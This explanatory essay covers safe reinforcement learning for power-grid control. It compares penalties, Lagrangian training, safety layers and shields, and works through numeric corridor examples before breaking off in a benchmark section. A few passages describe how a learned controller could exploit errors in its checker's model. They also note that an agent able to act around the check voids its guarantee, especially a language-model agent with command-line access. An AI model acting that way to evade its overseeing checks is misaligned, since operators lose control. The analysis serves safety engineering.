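# What safe reinforcement learning for power grids teaches about constraining learned agents

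## How learned grid controllers are kept within physical limits

Safe reinforcement learning for power grids is the study of how a computer can learn by trial and error to run part of an electricity network without violating the network's physical limits. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace the term "safe reinforcement learning" to a 2015 definition by J. García and date its first use on a power-system problem, electric vehicle charging, to 2020.

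Research on learned grid controllers matters outside electrical engineering because a grid is an unusually favourable place to constrain a learned agent. Its limits are numbers, and engineers have equations that predict whether an action will break them. A method that fails on a grid is therefore unlikely to work on an agent whose limits nobody can write down. Success on a grid is harder to interpret, because we would need to know how much of it came from the equations.

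### What a grid operator controls

A transmission grid carries power at 100,000 to 765,000 volts from power stations to substations nearer the consumers, where transformers step the voltage down. The company that runs it, the transmission system operator, cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer, because power divides among all the available lines according to the laws of physics. The operator can only change the conditions that determine how it divides. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists the operator's options as changing the output of generators, the charging of any batteries, and the layout of the network. Changes to the layout are called topology actions. The operator can open or close a line, or split a substation so that lines that met at one point now meet at two. Changing the output of generators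 ("redispatch") costs money, while topology actions cost almost nothing, which explains much of the interest in them.

Engineers predict the effect of any such change with a calculation they call power flow. For each node $i$ of the network it balances the power entering against the power leaving:

$$P_i = \sum_j V_i V_j \left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is generation minus demand at node $i$, $V$ is the size of the voltage, $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle by which the alternating voltage at node $i$ leads the one at node $j$, and $G$ and $B$ describe the electrical properties of the lines. A companion equation covers reactive power, the part that swings back and forth and supports the voltage without delivering energy. A computer solves the equations for the voltages and angles, which determine the flow on every line. The linear "DC" approximation makes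 the flow on a line proportional to the angle difference between its ends. It is much quicker to solve, but it leaves out reactive power and voltage limits.

The best-known limit is thermal. A line that carries too much current heats up, sags towards the ground and may be permanently damaged. Line loading, written $\rho$, is the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit, so any value above 1 is an overload. Voltage has to stay in a band around its nominal value; one study in Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, counts any departure of more than 5 per cent as a violation. Ramping limits restrict how fast generators can raise or lower their output. Supply has to match demand from second to second, or the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its nominal 50 or 60 hertz. N-1 security is the overarching operating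 rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single component.

Opening one line can push others past their limits. In a hypothetical example, a town draws 180 megawatts from a distant power station over three identical parallel lines, each with a thermal limit of 80 megawatts. Each line carries 60 megawatts, a loading of 0.75. If a controller opens one line, the other two carry 90 megawatts each, a loading of 1.125. If nobody intervenes, protection equipment disconnects one of them, leaving the last line to carry all 180 megawatts, more than twice its limit. That line then trips too, and the town loses power. A cascade in a real network works the same way with more lines. The blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada affected about 50 million people, and contact between power lines and overgrown trees in Ohio was among the early failures.

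The corridor in this example did not meet the N-1 rule even before the controller acted. All three lines were closed and each had a loading of only 0.75, but the failure of any one would still have produced the overload. The corridor would have met the rule only up to 160 megawatts. This matters for reading the research because the basic rules of Grid2Op, the main public simulator for topology control, penalise actual overloads and disconnections but do not require the N-1 margin that real operators keep.

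### Learning by trial and error

Operators already have optimisation software, but it struggles with topology, which is where a learned controller might help. In a 2020 competition run on a simulated grid of only 36 substations, the controller had about 65,000 topology actions to choose from at each step, and planning several steps ahead multiplies that number. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the full optimisation problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large instance quickly. Checking one proposed action is far easier because it takes a single power-flow calculation, or one per component for an N-1 check. Most of the methods below therefore use a learned rule to propose an action and a physics calculation to test it.

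Reinforcement learning produces the guess. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, which on a grid includes the flows, the generation, the demand and the current layout. It takes an action $a_t$, say opening a line. It receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the result, for instance by the spare capacity left on the lines. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts it to maximise the expected total reward

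$$J_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the deep variety of reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. The French operator RTE brought this approach to topology control in 2019 with a competition series, Learning to Run a Power Network.

An agent learns what an action does by taking it, so training requires bad actions as well as good ones, and early in training the agent picks actions more or less at random. Yu and colleagues consider this acceptable only in a simulator or in a system that can't be seriously harmed, since random switching on a live grid could cause a major accident. Training on a live grid would also take too long. It can require millions of steps, and at one step every five minutes, the interval Grid2Op uses, a million steps take nine and a half years.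 Su and colleagues find training on real equipment mainly in building energy management, where a poor decision does little harm, such as making a room too warm.

A policy that behaves well in a simulator may misbehave on the real grid, because the simulator doesn't match the grid exactly. Researchers therefore want more than good results in training.

### Four ways of imposing a limit

In the town's corridor, a controller can have a respectable reason for opening a line. In a meshed network the switch pushes some power onto other routes and may relieve a crowded line further along. Suppose the policy has picked up that habit in hours of light demand and now proposes the same switch at 180 megawatts. (The sums below ignore the diverted share.)

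The penalty method subtracts an amount from the reward for every violation during training, for example $\lambda \max(0, \rho - 1)$ for the worst line, with a fixed weight $\lambda$. Suppose relieving the crowded line earns 2 points. At $\lambda = 10$ the penalty for the overload of 0.125 is 1.25, so opening the line still gives a net gain. At $\lambda = 20$ the penalty is 2.5, and opening the line gives a net loss. Su and colleagues describe how a low weight leaves the policy unaffected by the limit, while a high one makes it too conservative to explore. With a weight in between, the policy may stay close to the limit and occasionally exceed it. After training, this method does not check the policy's actions before they are carried out, so if the neural network selects the wrong action on this particular evening, the line opens.

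The Lagrangian method takes the choice of weight out of the designer's hands. It starts from a constrained Markov decision process, which is the ordinary learning problem with a second quantity to track: maximise the reward $J_R$ subject to $J_C \le \varepsilon$, where $J_C$ is the expected amount of violation and $\varepsilon$ the amount the designer will accept. The algorithm then works on the combined objective

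$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - \varepsilon)$$

and raises $\lambda$ whenever violations exceed the target, lowering it when they fall below. For the corridor, the price of opening the line climbs during training until the policy does it rarely enough. "Enough" usually refers to an average, though. With a target of 0.01 for the mean overload, a line could sit at 1.125 for 8 per cent of the time, almost two hours a day, and the policy would count as compliant. That may be acceptable for a line that tolerates brief heating, and unacceptable for a limit that must hold at every instant. A stricter target helps, but the method still promises nothing about the next action.

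A safety layer leaves the reward alone and acts on the output of the policy. It takes the proposed action and replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the limits, by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$a^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a'} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s, a') \le 0$$

where $h$ measures by how much an action would exceed a limit. "Nearest" makes most sense for actions that vary continuously, so let the policy's proposal have two parts: open the line, and keep the distant station at 180 megawatts. With the line open, each megawatt from the station adds half a megawatt to each remaining line, and the excess on each is 10. The smallest correction is to lower the station to 160 and have a gas turbine in the town supply the other 20. The original version of the method, as Su and colleagues explain it, uses a learned linear approximation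 of $h$ and assumes that at most one limit is at stake at a time, which reduces the correction to a one-line formula. (The two identical lines here amount to one limit.) Ramping can spoil it. If the turbine can pick up only 10 megawatts in the next five minutes, no safe action with the line open exists, and the layer needs some other option.

A shield uses a model of the grid to block any action after which safety could no longer be maintained, and hands control to a fallback. Suppose the same corridor carries only 150 megawatts in mid-afternoon. Opening a line gives loadings of 0.94, so a check of the next step alone would approve it. But suppose also that demand will reach 180 megawatts by evening, the line cannot be closed again for some hours, and the town's turbine is already at full output. No later action could then prevent the overload. A shield that looks far enough ahead blocks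 the switching in the afternoon, and the fallback leaves the line closed. Yu and colleagues divide the design into a trigger, which decides when to intervene, and a backup policy, which takes over. The usual backup is model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises over a short horizon using a model of the system. One scheme they describe has two backups, one that holds the system near a safe resting point and another that brings it back there. A shield can come with a mathematical proof, which is valid as long as the shield's model and assumptions are valid.

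Safety layers and shields both sit outside the policy and can change or block an action before it takes effect. The literature does not separate them as cleanly as the definitions above suggest. Su and colleagues distinguish them by timing, with a shield's rules set before training begins and a safety layer's correction computed when the agent proposes an action. However, Yu and colleagues describe newer shields that also run their checks when the agent proposes an action. It is probably more useful to distinguish methods that make a small correction to the current action from those that judge whether a safe course of action remains.

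The two reviews also disagree about which method is most common in power systems. Su and colleagues name the Lagrangian method, while Yu and colleagues name projection to the nearest safe action, though some of the disagreement may come from how they sort the papers. There is less dispute about how strictly each method enforces limits. Su and colleagues put safety layers and shields among the methods that can guarantee a hard limit, and penalties and Lagrangian training among those that can only encourage compliance. They warn that constraints that hold in theory may still fail in deployment, because simulation models differ from real systems and because renewable output and demand are uncertain.

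Whether a shield only checks a policy or also trains it depends on whether the designer lowers the policy's reward after a veto. Yu and colleagues observe that if the reward stays the same, the policy never learns to avoid the blocked action, so the shield has to stay in place permanently. If a veto lowers the reward, the policy learns from it, and they say a well-trained policy no longer needs the shield in operation. That second conclusion seems too optimistic, because removing the shield leaves a policy shaped by penalties, with all the weaknesses of the penalty method and nothing to check its actions.

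### An early borrowing from AI safety

*Learning to control in power systems* (Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applies a taxonomy from AI safety research to the electric grid. Such taxonomies group accidents by origin: a wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, or bad behaviour during learning, including failure when conditions differ from those in training. On a grid, a reward that included line loading but omitted voltage would be a wrong objective. The paper concentrates on four concrete safety problems and illustrates them, along with measures against them, in two case studies. One covers frequency regulation, the second-by-second balancing of supply and demand. The other covers control of a distribution system, the lower-voltage network that reaches homes and businesses. The paper then offers guidelines for making safety risk a central part of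 the design, a broader aim than adding a check to a finished controller.

Frequency regulation shows why the worry was reasonable. The heavy spinning rotors of conventional power stations resist sudden changes in frequency, a property called inertia. Wind and solar plants connect through electronics and contribute little inertia, so a grid's total now varies with the weather and the time of day. In the doctoral thesis *Learning and Control Systems for the Integration of Renewable Energy into Grids*, Hidalgo-Gonzalez (2020) trained a simple controller with fixed settings to imitate a set of optimal controllers, each computed for a different level of inertia. On a simulated twelve-node network, it performed about as well as the optimal controllers. To keep the grid stable at low inertia, however, Hidalgo-Gonzalez added "virtual inertia", a hand-designed control term that mimics the spinning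 mass. The thesis is limited evidence about safe reinforcement learning because the controller learned by imitation and was tested on one small system.

The four methods leave open who keeps a learned controller up to date, a question the thesis also addresses. Hidalgo-Gonzalez argues that operators have to tie such controllers to their planning cycles, so that behaviour learned on last year's grid remains adequate on this year's, and remarks that this kind of analysis is often missing from the power-systems literature. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) similarly complains that researchers had discussed the promise of learned controllers more than their safety requirements. The gap has since narrowed. Jin's 2025 survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, has chapters on safe learning with and without a model and on the architecture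 of safety systems, and it covers runtime assurance, the practice of supervising a controller while it operates.

### Three lessons, and what would count against them

People who work on other learned agents could take three lessons from this practice. All three sound plausible, which is a reason to say in advance what would disprove them.

The first lesson is that an outside check enforces hard limits better than training does. Trials on the same grid could refute this if a policy trained with penalties or a Lagrangian method broke limits as rarely as a checked policy did, including under outages and demand patterns absent from its training. A comparison with one carelessly chosen penalty weight is weak evidence, because the results depend heavily on the weight. The case for checks would also be weaker if they held the limits but had unacceptable side effects, for example if a checked controller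 kept every line below its rating but cut off more customers than an unchecked one.

The resulting guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. In one sense this is true by definition, because a proof about a model applies only to that model, but experiments can measure how fast protection weakens as the model becomes less accurate. Researchers can give the check incorrect line data, poor forecasts or an outdated network layout and count the violations. If these stay near zero well beyond the error the designers allowed for, the opening claim is too pessimistic, and a rough model may be enough. The claim would also be wrong if the policy's own training regularly compensated for the check's errors.

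The last lesson, that the fallback provides much of the safety, can be tested with two experiments. One removes the fallback and keeps the learned policy. The other keeps the check and the fallback but replaces the learned policy with a crude or even random one. If failures barely rise in the first experiment and soar in the second, the learned policy was preventing most of them and the lesson is false. If failures soar in the first and barely rise in the second, a good safety record is weak evidence of what the agent has learned, and anyone copying the arrangement elsewhere needs a fallback as good as the grid's. Even on a grid, choosing a good fallback is harder than it looks, because leaving the switches alone is a sound response to a bad proposal when the grid is lightly loaded but allows a cascade to begin when a line is already at 1.125 times its limit.

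## What a safety guarantee proves and what it assumes

Safety layers and shields can come with theorems that hold only under certain conditions. A typical theorem for a grid would establish that no sequence of approved actions will overload a line if the network behaves as the model predicts, the sensors report its true state, and the controller starts from a safe state. Most of the doubt is about whether these conditions hold. The proof is often short, and most of the work goes into finding out which states are safe.

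### Working backwards from unsafe states

A state can satisfy every limit even though a violation is already unavoidable, as in the town's corridor in mid-afternoon with one line open and 150 megawatts flowing. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, therefore distinguish states that satisfy the limits now from states in which the policy will keep satisfying them. A check requires knowing the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits.

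*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute the safe set by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and everything that might happen next. It assigns no probabilities, so unlikely events count as much as likely ones. The algorithm starts with the unsafe states, those in which the system has already broken a limit. It then looks for states where, whatever the agent does, some possible outcome leads into that set. It marks these as dangerous, adds them to the set and repeats the search until it finds no more. The remaining states are the safe set. In the article's example, a delivery drone flies over a grid of cells in a southwesterly wind. The cell just west of a building is dangerous because the wind may carry the drone into the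 wall whether it heads north or east.

The same procedure works on the corridor. Suppose that demand can rise by at most 10 megawatts an hour and never exceeds 180, that the town's turbine is already at full output, and that a line, once opened, must stay open for three hours. The unsafe states are those with two lines in service and more than 160 megawatts flowing. The first pass backwards adds states where the line can't be closed for another hour and demand is above 150, since demand might pass 160 before then. The second pass adds states with two hours left and demand above 140, and the third adds those with three hours left and demand above 130. The search stops there because a controller with all three lines closed can leave them closed. The shield therefore allows a line to be opened only when demand is 130 megawatts or less.

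From any state in the safe set, at least one action leads to another state in the set, whatever happens in the environment. By induction, a controller that takes only such actions never leaves the set. This holds even for a half-trained or random policy, so the guarantee covers training as well as deployment. The shield is conservative because it allows for demand climbing at its maximum rate for three hours running. On most afternoons that doesn't happen, so the shield will often block a harmless switch at 140 megawatts.

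The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions, but the number of possible network layouts doubles with each switchable line. A network with 100 such lines has about $10^{30}$ layouts, even before counting levels of demand. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states. They recommend leaving out every feature that has no bearing on safety, but accept that real applications may need far more states. The alternative is to describe the safe set by inequalities instead of listing its members, which works for some kinds of grid control.

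The model also specifies what the surroundings can do. If a breaker jams and the line stays open for five hours, a switch that the shield approved at 125 megawatts can end with 175 flowing over two lines, even though every step of the proof was correct. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee is always relative to the model, and that a shield gives no protection against a state the model wrongly marks as harmless. In their first demonstration, a shielded drone never collided with a second, hostile drone, even during training, whereas an unshielded one collided many times before it learned to keep clear. The experiment is good evidence that shielding can speed up learning, but the simulated world followed the movement rules in the shield's model, so it provides no evidence about what happens when those rules are wrong.

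### When some risk is unavoidable

Any power line may fail at any moment, so no state would count as safe if a shield required the grid to survive every combination of failures. A probabilistic shield instead uses a probabilistic model and allows a small risk. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues prefer, an action counts as safe if, after taking it, the agent could still keep the probability of harm within the next $h$ steps at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$. The horizon has to be finite because an event with a tiny chance at every step will happen eventually.

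This definition promises less than it appears to, as a small example in the article shows. In each of four steps the agent can choose a cautious action, which carries no risk, or a risky one, which has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm. The specification limits the probability of harm over the four steps to 10 per cent, so the agent can afford the risky action once. Suppose it takes the risk at the first step, gets away with it, and proposes the risky action again. If it were cautious from then on, the remaining chance of harm would be 10 per cent, which is within the limit, so the shield approves. The same reasoning applies at the third step and the fourth. An agent that takes the risk every time comes to harm with probability

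$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

against a stated limit of 0.10. The shield approved each action because a safe continuation existed, but nothing made the agent follow it.

Könighofer and colleagues consider two stricter rules. Under the first, the shield blocks the risky action if the agent has already used it, but such shields are hard to compute and restrict the agent for past risks even when those caused no harm. Under the second, the shield always blocks the risky action, which in other environments may leave the agent with no permitted action. They keep the lenient rule and acknowledge its drawback, which gets worse over longer periods. In their second demonstration, a drone flies through gusty wind under a shield that looks 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the rule alone would allow a reckless agent in an unlucky environment a total risk of $1 - 0.95^{20}$,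 or 64 per cent. The drones had no incentive to be reckless, because their reward also penalised crashes. Violations fell as the threshold tightened, and the drones with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent learned faster and earned higher rewards than either the unshielded drone or the one with a threshold of zero.

A shield can meet the stated limit if it keeps accounts. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach to every state a number $q$, the probability of harm that the agent may still incur from there. When the agent acts, it must also say what allowance $q'$ it will have in each state that might follow, and the shield insists that

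$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q'(s') \le q$$

where an unsafe state counts as 1 and no allowance may be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from that state. In the four-step example the agent starts with $q = 0.1$. Taking the risky action requires $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,q' \le 0.1$, so $q' = 0$, and the agent has to be cautious from then on. If the risky action had a 4 per cent chance of harm instead, the allowance would fall from 0.1 to 0.0625 and then to 0.023, which rules out a third use. The total risk of the two permitted uses is 7.8 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys these accounts stays within the original limit, and they remark that an earlier probabilistic shield, from 2020, may violate safety in practice.

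A simpler repair is to divide the allowance among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own threshold and requires the thresholds to add up to no more than the overall limit. This is easy to apply but can leave part of the allowance unused. For example, dividing 10 per cent equally over four steps gives 2.5 per cent a step, which blocks the risky action altogether even though using it once would have been acceptable.

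Both repairs depend on the probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designer knows every probability that affects safety. If a risky action has a 20 per cent chance of harm but the model uses 10 per cent, the risk budget will still balance and the agent will run twice the permitted risk. RECREG also has two modes with weaker guarantees than safety from the start of training. One estimates the probabilities from experience and gives a statistical guarantee. The other learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, and has only a proof that the estimates converge. *ProSh* (2025) similarly keeps a risk budget without a known model, and its two conditions, that the budget balances from step to step and that some policy can stay within it, hold only approximately.

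### Averages and single steps

The Lagrangian method also has theorems, but they concern an average. Suppose a grid company sets a target of at most ten overloads a month on average. A controller that causes none for nine months and 100 in the tenth meets the target, even though all 100 may well have happened in one evening, as a cascade.

Discounting can make the average even more lenient. The expected violation $J_C$ is usually discounted by the same factor as the reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step every five minutes, an overload 24 hours from now counts about 5.5 per cent as much as one now. Goodall and Belardinelli mention this as a reason why it is hard to control a system's long-run behaviour with such constraints.

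Some limits naturally apply to an average or a total. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) gives total energy consumption as an example. A limit that must hold at every instant needs a different formulation. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this a state-wise constrained Markov decision process, which requires the cost of every transition to stay within bounds.

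The two formulations are closer than they look. As *FISAR* (2020) points out, a designer can turn a per-step limit into a cumulative one by charging a cost of 1 for every step in violation, without discounting, over a fixed period. If $N$ is the number of violations in that period, then

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N]$$

so a policy whose expected number of violations is at most 0.01 has at most a 1 per cent chance of any violation at all. With a target of ten a month the inequality is useless. With a target of zero it gives the per-step guarantee exactly. On paper, then, a strict enough average would do.

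The theorem describes the solution of the optimisation problem, but training may not find that solution. Hao and colleagues note that as violations become rare, feedback about them becomes sparse, so the algorithm has the least to learn from when the policy is nearly good enough. They add that adjusting the multiplier can make training unstable. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) point out in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm estimates future violations with a neural network that may be wrong, and that nothing in the optimisation forces the finished policy to respect even those estimates.

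In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) trained a controller to keep the rotor angles of generators within 0.1 radian of their normal values on a simulated nine-node grid. The policy trained with a hand-tuned penalty stayed within the limit by the end of training, but broke it in testing under a new sequence of disturbances. Training had sampled only some of the possible disturbances, so the policy's behaviour under the rest was unknown.

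Hao and colleagues train the agent with updates that combine the direction that improves the reward with the direction that reduces predicted risk. They prove that, for small enough steps, every update does both. The proof assumes exact gradients, but a real algorithm estimates them from samples. Even with exact gradients, the proof would show only that predicted risk falls from one update to the next, not that any particular action is safe.

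### What model error costs

If a line has a limit of 100 megawatts and the check's model can be wrong by as much as 5 megawatts, the check must reject any action predicted to put more than 95 megawatts on the line. A predicted flow of 96 megawatts, for example, could be a real flow of 101. With this margin the guarantee holds despite the model's error, but 5 megawatts that the line could usually have carried go unused.

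Looking further ahead costs more, because the model starts each new prediction from an earlier one that was already wrong. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds up to 5 megawatts of its own. The possible error is 5 megawatts after one step, $1.2 \times 5 + 5 = 11$ after two, and $1.2 \times 11 + 5 = 18.2$ after three. A three-step check must therefore reject any plan whose predicted flow at the third step exceeds 81.8 megawatts. With a growth factor $g$, the margin needed at step $k$ is

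$$m_k = 5\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{k-1})$$

and the growth factor soon matters more than the 5 megawatts.

| Steps ahead | Margin in MW, $g = 0.8$ | Margin in MW, $g = 1$ | Margin in MW, $g = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 15 | 18.2 |
| 6 | 18.4 | 30 | 49.6 |
| 9 | 21.6 | 45 | 104.0 |

At nine steps and a factor of 1.2, the margin exceeds the limit, so the check would reject everything. The corridor needed a check that looks hours ahead, but with a poor model such a check has to leave most of the line's capacity unused.

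Feedback offers a way out, and Tabas and Zhang's method relies on it. They write the behaviour of the grid near its normal operating point as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + E d_t$$

where $x$ collects the deviations in frequency and rotor angle, $u$ is what the controller does with batteries and other fast devices, and $d$ is a disturbance of limited size. They then look for a region of states and a simple linear controller such that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of the region. Control engineers call this a robust controlled-invariant set. It is a safe set that inequalities describe, so nobody has to list its members. The check looks only one step ahead and asks whether the next state will be inside the region under the worst disturbance.

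In the one-line example, suppose a battery corrects 0.4 of any deviation at each step, which lowers the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.8. A deviation of 25 megawatts then becomes at most $0.8 \times 25 + 5 = 25$ megawatts at the next step. A margin of 25 megawatts is therefore enough to keep a planned flow of 75 megawatts safe indefinitely, whereas predicting nine steps ahead without correction takes a margin of 104 megawatts. The margin is smaller because the actual deviation is measured and corrected at every step, which requires a reliable measurement and 10 megawatts of battery power in reserve.

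Tabas and Zhang estimate their error bound conservatively from the capacity of the uncontrolled loads, which is about as reliable as such a bound can be. They say a designer can widen the disturbance to also cover wrong line data and the error of the linear approximation, though the size of those errors is harder to know. They leave changes in network layout to future work, which is a serious gap for topology control because opening a line changes the matrix $A$ and therefore the region the proof relies on.

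A bound that comes from past data is weaker. Suppose the error stayed below 5 megawatts in 999 of every 1,000 past predictions. With one check every five minutes, a controller working right at the permitted edge would exceed the limit about once every three and a half days. A learned controller probably will work near the edge, because its reward increases as it uses more of the capacity. Training may even steer it toward situations where the model underestimates the flow, because it can carry more power in them. Past data would then understate the errors that occur under this controller. Researchers have run trials to measure how much protection remains when the model is wrong.

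### The assumptions behind the theorems

The proofs differ, but for a guarantee to mean anything on a real system, five things have to be true.

- The specification is correct. A rule that mentions only line loading is satisfied by a controller that protects the lines by cutting off the town. Rules can include time: Goodall and Belardinelli handle requirements such as "no line may be over its limit for three steps in a row" by adding a small counter to the state. But "power eventually returns" sets no deadline, so no finite record can prove a breach. At most, Könighofer and colleagues explain, a shield can keep the agent out of states where the goal has become impossible.
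- The model's error has a known bound. This covers the physics, the forecasts and, for a probabilistic shield, the probabilities.
- The check observes the state. If the control room believes that an open breaker is closed, the check will vet actions for a different grid. When the check sees only part of the state, the exact computation becomes very hard or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Könighofer and colleagues describe a conservative substitute, which approves fewer actions than are really safe.
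- A safe action is always available. The system has to start inside the safe set, and every state in the set needs a way to remain there. If an unforeseen event takes the system outside, the theorem has nothing more to offer. Könighofer and colleagues then recommend a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available.
- The agent cannot act around the check. Every command that affects the limits must pass through it, and it must answer before the command takes effect. If a second controller can switch lines on the same corridor, a check that vets only the first one proves nothing about the corridor.

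Könighofer and colleagues take the last of these for granted and draw the shield between the agent and its environment. This is reasonable for a grid controller, because it can only send switching commands and set-points through known channels. It would be risky to assume the same for a language-model agent with a command line and an internet connection.

A mistake in any of the five assumptions can undo the guarantee without any sign in the proof. Some assumptions are easier to check than others. Engineers can measure prediction error and test whether a fallback works, but a requirement missing from the specification is discovered only when someone notices the harm it would have covered.

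### Building the check into the policy

A check that corrects a finished policy can make it clumsy, because the policy never learned to work with the corrections. Several methods therefore build the check into the policy network, so training takes it into account. In Tabas and Zhang's method, a neural network outputs a point in a fixed box, and a formula stretches the box to fit the current set of safe actions. Suppose a battery's safe output at this moment runs from −10 to 30 megawatts, and the simple linear controller would choose 10. A network output of 0 then means 10 megawatts, 0.5 means 20, and 1 means 30. Every network output maps to a safe action, so no action needs to be corrected afterward. On the nine-node grid, this policy ran at lower cost than the linear controller, with the same guarantee.

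The formula needs an explicit safe set, which nobody can compute for complicated nonlinear systems. Yun and colleagues instead define the set using a learned backup policy. They start with a small region near a resting point, such as a quadrotor hovering, in which a standard linear controller provably keeps the system. The backup policy then learns to reach that region from elsewhere without breaking a limit on the way. It receives a reward of $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ below 1, for arriving safely after $N$ steps and zero otherwise, so it learns to arrive quickly. The safe set consists of all states from which the backup policy safely reaches the region within a fixed time. The controller checks whether the current state belongs to this set by simulating the backup policy forward from that state, so nobody has to prove that the learned policy works in general.

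The last layer of the task policy is a projection, as in an ordinary safety layer. It replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that still lets the backup return the system to a safe state. The backup's next action always meets this condition, so the projection always has a solution. The training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the corrected one, so the policy can learn with the layer in place. The safety theorem holds for any task policy, including an untrained one. The layer is part of the network but works as an external check, because its constraints come from the physical model and the frozen backup, and task training cannot loosen them.

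Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on a lane-keeping vehicle and on a quadrotor flying a vertical loop that would take it through a 3-metre ceiling. They trained ten policies with each method and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes. On the quadrotor, their policies never crossed the ceiling and had a typical position error of 0.59 metres. Lagrangian training kept 58.6 per cent of episodes safe, and training with a low penalty kept 47.3 per cent safe. A high penalty raised this to 99.9 per cent, with a worst overshoot of 4 millimetres and a position error of 1.14 metres. On the lane-keeping task, the high-penalty policies were safe in every episode. Compared with a well-chosen penalty, then, the layer added almost nothing to observed safety, but it roughly halved the tracking error and came with a proof.

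The quality of the backup greatly affected performance. With a hand-designed backup instead of the learned one, the quadrotor was just as safe, but its position error rose to 1.34 metres. A policy can only enter states from which its backup can recover, and the hand-designed backup could recover from 36 per cent of the tested states near the ceiling, compared with 69 per cent for the learned one.

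Yun and colleagues also removed the layer from one trained quadrotor policy. The policy then crossed the ceiling in every one of 1,000 episodes, by about half a metre on average. When they instead added the layer to a policy trained without any constraint, every episode was safe, but the errors were much larger. Training through the layer had reduced them by 41 to 45 per cent. The first policy had learned to fly well with the layer, but not to stay below the ceiling without it. The layer therefore has to stay in place permanently, as does a shield that vetoes actions without reducing the policy's reward.

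The method deals thoroughly with one of the five assumptions. It ensures that a safe action is always available, provided the system starts in a state from which the backup can return it to safety. The specification must still be right, the controller must observe the full state, and every command must go through the layer. The method's requirements for the model are stricter than Tabas and Zhang's. Its theorem requires known dynamics with no randomness, while theirs needs a linear model but tolerates any disturbance within a bound. Yun and colleagues suggest that a simulator could replace the equations, with added safety margins where its predictions are only approximate. They leave this to future work, along with uncertain dynamics and hardware tests. They argue that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

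Better margins alone would not be enough to apply the method to a transmission grid. Demand and wind are inherently uncertain, and a grid has thousands of state variables, compared with the quadrotor's ten. Projection also needs a convex set of permitted actions, meaning that any action between two permitted ones is also permitted. Battery and generator outputs can meet this condition, but switching can't, because a line is either open or closed. A check on topology actions therefore has to test the candidates one at a time.

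## Simulated trials of penalties against external checks

Proving what an external check guarantees doesn't show that the check is necessary, because a policy trained with penalties might respect every limit in practice. To find out, researchers have to run both kinds of controller on the same grid, but most test only constrained training or only an external check. The best direct comparison comes from a small isolated grid, not a transmission network.

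### Constrained training on a transmission grid

RTE designed Grid2Op, the simulator used in its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. LF Energy, an open-source foundation, now hosts it. At each five-minute step, the simulator draws any random faults, such as a storm knocking out a line, applies the controller's action and any scheduled maintenance, and then solves the full power-flow equations. The episode ends at once if demand goes unmet or part of the network is cut off from the rest. A line that stays overloaded for more than two or three steps disconnects automatically and can't be reconnected until a cooldown period ends. The usual score is survival, the fraction of the episode for which the grid keeps running.

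*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned the simulator into a standard benchmark with the help of French, British and German grid operators. Competition entrants had each picked their own inputs and short list of actions, which made their results hard to compare. RL2Grid standardizes both and lengthens the episode to a month, or about 8,000 steps. It also adds two kinds of constrained task, which earlier work on topology control had lacked.

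One constraint covers load shedding, here meaning that generation falls short of demand, and islanding, the splitting of the network into disconnected parts. Each adds a cost of 1 at any step where it occurs, and the permitted total is zero. The other constraint covers overloads. Its cost at time $t$ is

$$C(t) = \sum_{\ell} \left(O_{\ell,t} + D_{\ell,t}\right)$$

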